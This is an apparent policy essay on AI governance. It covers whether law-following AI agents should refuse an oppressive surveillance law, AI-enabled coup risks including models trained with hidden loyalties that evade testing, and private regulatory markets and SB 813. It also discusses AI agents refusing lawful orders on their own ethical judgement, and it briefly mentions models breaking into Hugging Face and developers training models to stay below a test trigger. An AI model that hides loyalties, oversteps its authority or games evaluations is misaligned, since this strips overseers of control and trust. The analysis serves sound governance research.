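Radbruch's formula would be hard for an AI agent to apply to the surveillance statute. Tracking politicians is much less extreme than the cases Radbruch had in mind, and people would disagree about whether it is intolerable. A law that named only opposition parties would fail the equality test, but a careful drafter would write "any politician suspected of foreign links" and leave the selection to the minister. German courts mostly applied the formula after the regimes had fallen, whereas an AI agent would have to apply it while the government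 that passed the law was still in power.

Hart's distinction is more useful than Radbruch's formula for designing an AI agent. The agent could report whether an order is lawful separately from whether it will carry the order out. If it refused a lawful order on moral grounds, it would have to say so, and legislators could debate the exception. An agent built on Radbruch's formula might report that the statute was invalid, which would present a moral judgement as a legal one. But Hart offers no test for deciding which valid laws the agent should disobey.

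### Fuller's eight requirements as a checklist

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller listed eight requirements for a legal system. They concern how a government makes and applies its rules more than what the rules aim for, so an agent could check whether many of them are met.

| Requirement | What an agent could check |
|---|---|
| General | Does the law set rules, or single out individuals? |
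| Public | Has the government published it? |
| Prospective | Does it apply only to future acts? |
| Clear | Do independent readers agree on what it covers? |
| Consistent | Can people obey it without breaking another law? |
| Possible to obey | Can people do what it demands? |
| Stable | Does it change too often for people to plan? |
| Applied as written | Do officials' actions match the text? |

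The last check could expose misuse of the surveillance statute. Suppose opposition members make up half of the politicians who meet the legal test for foreign links, but 190 of the 200 people on the minister's list. A clerk who handles ten names might notice nothing, while an agent with data on both groups could report the mismatch. The minister could prevent this by withholding the data from the agent, so an outside auditor would also need access to it.

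Hart made a strong objection to Fuller's list in a 1965 review, comparing its requirements to the rules of good poisoning, which help a poisoner succeed but do not make poisoning moral. South Africa published many of its apartheid laws, applied them to future conduct and made them clear enough for police to arrest hundreds of thousands of people a year. Fuller thought that governments with evil aims would tend to break his requirements because they have more to hide. This is plausible for secret killings, but less so when a government is proud of its policy.

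A failed check would therefore be a good reason for an agent to stop and ask a court. But a law that passes all eight checks could still be oppressive, and the surveillance statute might well pass if the minister applied it evenly.

### When officials can no longer refuse

The South Korean intelligence official could decline to help partly because the commander needed him. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people and let a small group, or even one person, seize power. Their report for the research group Forethought concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking.

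Even dictators need other people to stay in power, as *AI-enabled coups* emphasises, because soldiers have to fight for them and civil servants have to run the government. AI could replace many of these people. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the likeliest to attempt a coup, and warns that it could happen in an established democracy. The report identifies three risks:

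- **Open loyalty.** Leaders could replace staff with AI that obeys only them.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, and tests might not detect this.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most powerful models for themselves.

To see how much the first risk could matter, suppose a secret, illegal order needs 50 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 92% (1 − 0.95^50). If 50 copies of one AI model do the work instead, the copies all respond alike, and the model has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that they stop the order is only 5%.

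The first figure is probably too high, because leaders choose loyal people for illegal jobs and officials influence one another. The copies' similarity could also help. If developers got the model to refuse such orders, it would refuse them in every office, including those where a frightened clerk would have given in.

Law-following AI would therefore replace part of the check that human officials provide. It would refuse illegal orders but not orders that a captured parliament had made legal. Human officials can refuse lawful orders too, or resign, but they often do neither. Most of the German civil service, for example, kept working after 1933.

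Governments could keep people in the most sensitive jobs instead. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of broad limits on government AI because such limits would deny the public better services, officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign governments will not limit their own use. These are good arguments for using AI in tax offices and hospitals, but they are weaker for domestic surveillance, where having officials who can refuse orders may justify slower work.

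Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an order needed three different models to cooperate, and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be 88%. This protection depends on the system requiring all three, because a minister who could choose among them would need only the most obedient one.

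### Three ways to limit obedience

Designers could rank constitutional limits above ordinary statutes. The agents would then refuse to carry out the surveillance law if it clearly violated a constitutional right to privacy, even if parliament had passed it correctly. This keeps the advantages of public, written rules, and a constitution is usually harder to change than a statute.

The objection is that rulers can capture constitutions and constitutional courts too. In 2011, Hungary's governing alliance, which held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, adopted a new constitution without any opposition votes. A government that controls the constitutional court would also control any AI agents that defer to the court, but agents that don't defer to it would be making constitutional law themselves.

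Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights law as a further standard where national law violates those rights. No single government can rewrite it, but it would give the opposition politicians only limited protection. The main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights lets governments suspend the right to privacy, within limits, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, though it never lets them suspend the ban on torture.

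Another option is to give the agents independent ethical judgment. Kolt and colleagues think a well-designed AI should clearly refuse to carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. Anthropic already relies on ethical judgment to some extent. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic notes that people seizing power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to refuse to help them, as a soldier or official might.

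But an agent's ethical judgment comes from its training, so this option gives power to the developer. A company could train its agents to regard a tax on AI companies as unjust. The Pentagon raised a related fear when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of the law. People have always made such choices, but they make them individually, while one AI system could make the same choice in every office that uses it.

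| Basis for refusal | No warrant | Disputed decree | Valid statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | Refuses | Depends on who interprets the law | Obeys |
| Constitution above statutes | Refuses | Refuses if the decree clearly exceeds emergency powers | Refuses if the statute clearly violates a right |
| Independent ethical judgment | Probably refuses | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |

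The remaining option is to limit what an agent does after it refuses. It could decline the task and explain why, but it could not sabotage the ministry's computers, lock the minister out or secretly help the opposition. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a similar suggestion from the forecast *AI 2027*, that military AI could stay out of an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. If the agent has misjudged the law, people can correct a refusal much more easily than an attack on the government.

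This restraint also makes the agent easier to bypass, because the minister can give the job to another model or to a loyal human team. Refusing to act is not always neutral either. If AI agents ran most of the police and all of them stopped work during a coup, they would help whichever side had more armed people. Purchasing rules could forbid the minister to switch to an agent without the same limits, and an independent body could receive a record of every refusal, so that the agent would not have to decide whom to tell.

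The most defensible design combines parts of all three options. The agents would refuse clearly illegal or unconstitutional orders, and would pause in disputed cases until a court ruled, except where a delay would endanger lives. They would also refuse to carry out any act on a short, published list, such as mass killing or helping to cancel an election, even if it became legal. A short list leaves less to the developer's judgement than general ethical discretion does, and people can debate it before a crisis.

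Tracking opposition politicians might not be on that list, because police sometimes have good reason to investigate a politician. A statute would also have to require the whole design, and the parliament that passed the surveillance law could repeal that statute. Parliament would at least have to do so in public, whereas a minister can quietly replace a reluctant official.

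## Registration and licensed private regulators: a proposal for new legal machinery

Rules about how AI agents must behave are of little use unless an authority knows which agents exist and can test them. The United States has no such authority. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that most debates about AI law skip this problem because they focus on what companies should have to do. Hadfield wants lawmakers to also build "legal infrastructure", meaning the institutions and procedures that produce rules and put them into effect. She proposes a register of frontier models, a register of AI agents, and a market of licensed private regulators.

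### A confidential register of frontier models

American law requires cars, pesticides and medical devices to be registered, but not AI models. China has registries for algorithms and chatbots. Registration matters more for AI than for most products because officials have few other ways to learn about AI models. A regulator can crash-test a car or read the patent on an engine, but frontier models are mostly trade secrets, and there is no established science for predicting what a new one will be able to do.

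Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed the register in 2023. Before offering a frontier model in the country, a developer would have to tell a national office:

- how much computation and data it used in training, and how many parameters the model has
- where the data came from
- which tests the developer ran
- what it knows about the model's abilities and risks.

The model would not have to pass any test. Officials would keep the information confidential and penalise developers for fraud or omissions. Hadfield suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. She argued that the government lacked knowledge of models above that threshold, without claiming that they would be dangerous from that point on.

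Business customers would help enforce the system. They would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work in the country, or face penalties. Foreign developers would therefore also need to register their models to reach American customers. If officials suspended a registration, every law-abiding customer would have to stop using the model. For example, if one developer reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had not tested for, officials could suspend similar models while they investigated. For suspensions to take effect quickly, a customer's software might have to check the register every time it used a model.

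That check is much harder for models with open weights, which people can run on their own computers. Hadfield does not settle whether companies should have to check the registration of models they run internally. Hadfield also considered open models too small to count as frontier models, but by public estimates, Meta had already used more computation to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, an open model released in 2024, than OpenAI did for GPT-4.

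The register would improve officials' knowledge at little expense, but the power to suspend models needs stronger safeguards than Hadfield describes. A register would make it easier to enforce orders like the one that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 without a hearing. A company whose model is suspended should therefore get written reasons and a court hearing within days. Confidentiality is also a risk, because it would keep journalists from finding out that officials had ignored a warning. Hadfield notes that lawmakers could pass separate rules on public disclosure.

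### Registering AI agents so that someone can be sued

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has proposed testing whether an AI agent can turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. An agent that passed might order goods, hire people, set prices and sign contracts without consulting its user. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier might have only an email address for it, but courts need a named defendant and a place to deliver legal papers.

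Companies once posed the same problem. American states solved it by making each company register an address and a person who accepts legal papers, so that nobody has to track down the shareholders. Hadfield would similarly give each AI agent a public identity linked to a person or company responsible for its actions. Legislators would still have to decide whether the user or the developer should be responsible.

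Hadfield also thinks agents may eventually need legal personhood, which would let them own property, sue and be sued. This goes further than the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, which would give agents duties but not necessarily rights. Hadfield would require agents with personhood to hold assets or insurance, because an agent without them couldn't pay damages.

Registration would also help with agents that run on a blockchain and have no owner anyone can find. Nobody could force such an agent to register, but banks and suppliers would have to refuse to deal with it, which would limit what it could earn. That refusal would not stop an agent that does its damage without trading, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did.

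### How a regulatory market would work

A register shows officials which models exist, but not what to require of their developers. Hadfield sees two reasons why governments struggle to decide this. One is a "technical deficit". A drug company knows how to run a clinical trial, but nobody has equally reliable methods for measuring or reducing a model's risks. The other is a "democratic deficit". Governments that lack technical skill leave companies and industry-led standards bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, as the EU has partly done with the AI Act.

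Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets as a remedy. Preventing biological attacks shows how one would run:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools without AI do.
2. Companies and non-profits apply for licences to act as private regulators.
3. Each private regulator works out its own tests and safety requirements for achieving the outcome.
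4. Every AI developer must sign up with one of them, pay it and meet its requirements.
5. The government checks whether each private regulator's methods achieve the outcome, and suspends or revokes the licence if they do not.

An elected government would decide how much risk is acceptable, which addresses the democratic deficit, and private investors would address the technical deficit by paying for research into testing. A private regulator that invented a cheaper test would win customers, and it could offer higher salaries than the EU's AI Office can.

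Hadfield compares this proposal with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules. But FINRA has a monopoly, and the SEC does not judge it by outcomes. FINRA therefore shows that a private body can regulate an industry under government supervision, but not that several competing bodies would do it well.

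The fifth step is the hardest. Officials can judge results when accidents are fairly common. Human drivers in the United States kill about 13 people per billion miles, so a private regulator of self-driving cars would have a meaningful record after a billion miles. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record. Suppose the models that one private regulator approves carry a 1% chance of disaster each year, and the models that a stricter competitor approves carry a 0.1% chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99^5), against 99.5% for the strict one.

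To tell them apart, officials would have to judge the quality of the tests, which requires much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply. The tests are also likely to become outdated quickly. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods. Hadfield accepts that the government would need technical staff, though perhaps fewer than if it regulated developers directly.

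### What happened to California's SB 813

California has come closest to trying the idea, with state senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813. Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI, backed the bill. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers volunteer for these checks to gain public trust and "legal clarity".

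In the 2025 version of the bill, legal clarity meant near-immunity from lawsuits. If a licensed private body had certified a model, people injured by the model could not win damages unless they proved intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. The family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars could not sue the company or the developer. The analysis also warns that private bodies might compete for customers by lowering their standards.

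The state's attorney general would have had to license at least one applicant and could not have changed that applicant's plans. Each applicant would have audited its own independence from the AI industry. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations could qualify, including itself. A group that hopes for a licence benefits from a lenient licensing law, just as an AI company benefits from a lenient safety law. McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had been careful, which a victim could rebut with evidence.

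By July 2026, California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards. The governor would have appointed most of its seven members, until the AI safety group Encode asked that the legislature appoint some of them (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field.

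Legislators then removed the commission as well. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed the remaining provisions on 9 September 2026, together with a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations".

| | Hadfield's market | SB 813 in April 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
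|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use a private regulator? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides how safe is safe enough? | Government | Private bodies, with the attorney general's approval | The law does not settle this |
| What does a developer gain? | Permission to operate | Near-immunity from injury claims | An audit that courts may consider |
| What can a bad private regulator lose? | Its whole business | Its licence | Its official recognition |

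The final law is much safer for victims than the original bill, but it is hardly a regulatory market, because it officially recognizes good auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

Other laws may create demand for licensed private regulators. Illinois already requires yearly audits, and the draft Great American AI Act would make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. Large AI companies also promised to bring in outside assessors in an accord with the White House on 29 September. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Her firm sells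 such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap, and California's criteria could help to fill it.

A compulsory audit can fail too if companies decide whether it applies to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools that was apparently too narrow to change much. Researchers checked 391 employers in the city and found published audits from only 18. Employers judged for themselves whether their software influenced decisions enough for the law to apply, so the researchers could not tell which of the others were breaking it.

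### Boeing inspects Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify American aircraft as safe, lets some Boeing employees do part of this work. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to them, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included certifying MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

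The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing had raised concerns in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the Democratic leaders of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

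The problem continued after the crashes. A Republican-led inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

Hadfield's private regulators would be separate from the AI developers they oversee, so this case is stronger evidence against letting developers certify themselves than against her proposal. But it shows how dependent a government can become on the companies it delegates to. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the delegated work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA did take back issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft that year, but it could not realistically have taken back all the delegated work.

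### Rating agencies and a regulator that lived on fees

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis were much closer to a regulatory market. American rules let banks and investment funds rely on ratings from agencies that the SEC recognised, and the seller of a bond chose and paid the agency. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. The agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities given the top rating that year.

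Hadfield can fairly answer that the government never set a standard of accuracy that the rating agencies had to meet. When Congress gave the SEC formal power over them in 2006, it also barred the SEC from regulating their methods. Her proposal would add this supervision.

Competition seems to have made the ratings worse, however. The growth of a third agency, Fitch, gave sellers another place to seek a high rating. In a 2011 study of corporate bonds, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and less useful for predicting defaults.

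Even public regulators can behave this way when they compete for fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of its income. In 2007, the large mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the agency from other federal supervisors. Washington Mutual collapsed the following year, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

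### When does leniency pay?

Whether a private regulator in Hadfield's market would behave better depends largely on what it could lose. Suppose a regulator could earn an extra $5 million by relaxing its tests, because more developers would sign up, and its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. Relaxing the tests would be profitable on average if the chance of losing the licence for doing so were below 12.5% (5 ÷ 40).

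The government has to discover the leniency and then act on it, so both chances matter:

| Chance that officials discover the leniency | How often they must then revoke the licence |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 12.5% of the time |
| 50% | More than 25% |
| 25% | More than 50% |
| 10% | Impossible, since even certain revocation is too weak |

The FAA's record on the second column is not encouraging. Nearly three years after the second MAX crash, DeFazio and Larsen (2022) complained in a letter to the Transportation Department's inspector general that the agency was reluctant even to consider civil penalties against Boeing over the aircraft.

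Hadfield wants several private regulators in each field so that the government can close one and rely on the rest. But if twice as many regulators shared the same profits, each licence would be worth only $20 million, and the chance of losing it would have to be above 25%. With very few regulators, each licence is valuable, but officials hesitate to revoke it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the collapse of its client Enron, which left four large firms to audit most big companies. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters three years later, prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial that might have left only three.

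A private regulator in this example can never lose more than $40 million, even if its leniency leads to a disaster that costs billions. The government could make it deposit a $60 million bond, which it would forfeit along with the licence. With $100 million at stake, a 5% chance of punishment would be enough to deter leniency. But a bond would keep out small newcomers, which the market needs for new ideas.

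### The scheme still needs a competent government

The most serious objection to regulatory markets is that they are circular. A government competent and independent enough to set good outcomes and close bad private regulators might not need the scheme. Hadfield, who calls the private regulators regulatory service providers (RSPs), concedes that the scheme's integrity "rests entirely on the capacity of government to regulate RSPs effectively".

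She answers that supervising private regulators is easier than supervising AI developers. There would be fewer of them, they would have to hand over whatever data their licences required, and each would have a reason to expose a competitor's false claims. She also thinks private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones, because they would not depend on politicians for their budgets and would lose everything if caught taking a bribe.

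Licensing private regulators is a good answer if the government is honest but ignorant. Officials who cannot design a test for biological risks may still be able to compare five tests and hear each test's inventor criticise the others. Licensing is a much weaker answer if the government is captured, because AI companies could lobby over the outcome instead of the tests.

Lobbyists could weaken this system with a small change of wording. The biological outcome compares a model with existing tools "without AI". If lobbyists got those two words removed, developers could compare each new model with the last one. If every model then added 10% to the risk, the risk after ten generations would be about 2.6 times as high (1.1^10), even though every private regulator had done its job honestly. A hostile government could also revoke the licence of a private regulator that approved a company the government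 wanted to punish.

Several older designs could reduce this dependence on officials' goodwill. Legislators would have to pass each one, but a good law, once passed, can bind officials who would rather not act.

### Giving outsiders the right to intervene

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the right to see all the information the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies, and take companies to court as the regulator can. In a regulatory market, such a group could ask a judge to suspend a lax private regulator when the government refused to.

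European data protection shows that this can work, though slowly. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. The authority declined to investigate, so he went to court, and the EU's highest court struck down two transatlantic data agreements. In 2023, ten years after the complaint, the Irish authority fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion, after other European regulators overruled its plan to impose no fine. If every case against a captured AI regulator took as long, the regulator could do harm for a decade before being corrected.

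American groups would find it harder to sue, because federal courts require plaintiffs to show that they themselves have been harmed. Groups also need money, and some of those most active on AI get it from AI companies. If a group funded by Anthropic had the right to sue OpenAI, it might serve the public or only Anthropic. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that companies could capture these groups too, and wanted the groups to compete for the role. Requiring groups to disclose their donors would help courts and officials judge the groups' motives.

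### Who pays, and where the staff go next

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), editors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss are more hopeful than Stigler. They argue that capture is a matter of degree and that governments can limit it. One way to limit it is to stop companies from choosing and paying whoever checks them.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the central funding alone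 mattered. Repeating a pollution measurement is also easier than checking someone's judgement about a new AI model.

AI evaluation has a similar funding problem. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, paid for by OpenAI, the company under investigation. Nothing suggests that this influenced METR's findings, but an evaluator with no other way to pay such bills has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. SB 813 lets companies pay their verifiers market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

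Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If five developers, each with $10 billion in annual revenue, paid 0.1% of it into a fund, the fund would receive $50 million a year, enough to cover 125 computing bills of $400,000. An independent body would also have to assign the evaluators. Otherwise, companies could still choose the most lenient ones. In 2010, the Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, but the final law only ordered a study.

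The evidence is more mixed for cooling-off periods, which bar officials from working or lobbying for the industry for a time after they leave government. In a 2012 study, Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when the senator left office. This suggests that clients were paying more for access than for knowledge, which supports a ban on lobbying former colleagues. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had, on average, been tougher in their cases than those who did not, perhaps because they wanted to impress future employers with their skill.

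Banning former officials from all industry jobs would also make it harder to hire AI experts. Barring them for a year or two from contacting their former office or working on the same cases would deter fewer of them. Private regulators would need the same rule for staff who leave to join a developer they have tested.

### Expiry dates and automatic triggers

A sunset clause makes a law or licence expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, licences would have lasted three years, and the attorney general could have revoked one earlier if new technology had made the holder's methods obsolete. Such limits help with the pacing problem because a private regulator could not keep its licence indefinitely while relying on a test designed for old models.

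An expiry date favours those who want a law to lapse. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. An AI safety duty with an expiry date would give the industry the same advantage. Expiry dates make more sense for things companies want, such as licences or a freeze on state laws, because companies then have to make their case again. Even so, renewal can become routine. Congress created a three-year programme of government support for terrorism insurance in 2002 and has since extended it four times.

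Automatic triggers bring a rule into force when something measurable happens. For example, Congress could pass a law requiring outside testing of every new model once any model exceeds a set score on a hacking test. The requirement would then take effect without another vote.

American banking law has used triggers since 1991. When a bank's capital falls below certain levels, regulators must restrict what it does, and they must normally close it if the capital nearly runs out. Congress's audit office concluded in 2011 that these triggers had not prevented large losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank's capital often falls only after trouble has begun. An AI trigger based on accidents would have the same weakness, so one based on tests of new models would be better.

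Officials can also tamper with the measurement. In May 2008, the Office of Thrift Supervision let the failing bank IndyMac count $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived in March. That kept the bank just above the level at which restrictions would have begun. IndyMac failed two months later. For AI, a body separate from the regulator should run the test and publish the score. It should preferably use questions that developers have not seen, because a company could otherwise train its model to stay just below the trigger.

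### Protecting people who report problems

Whistleblowers can tell the public what a company or a captured regulator would rather hide. The Senate's inquiry into the FAA began after whistleblowers contacted committee staff, but not until weeks after the second MAX crash.

Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In a 2010 study of 216 large American corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, but only 14% in other industries. Many health care frauds are committed against government insurance schemes, and a federal law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money the government recovers. Health care may differ in other ways that explain some of this large gap.

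California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). It does not offer them a share of the fines, which are so low that a share would rarely make up for a lost career in AI. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have required private regulators to enforce whistleblower protections at the companies they certified, but the final law has no such clause. Employees of a private regulator may need protection most of all, because they would be the first to know that it had relaxed a test to keep a customer.
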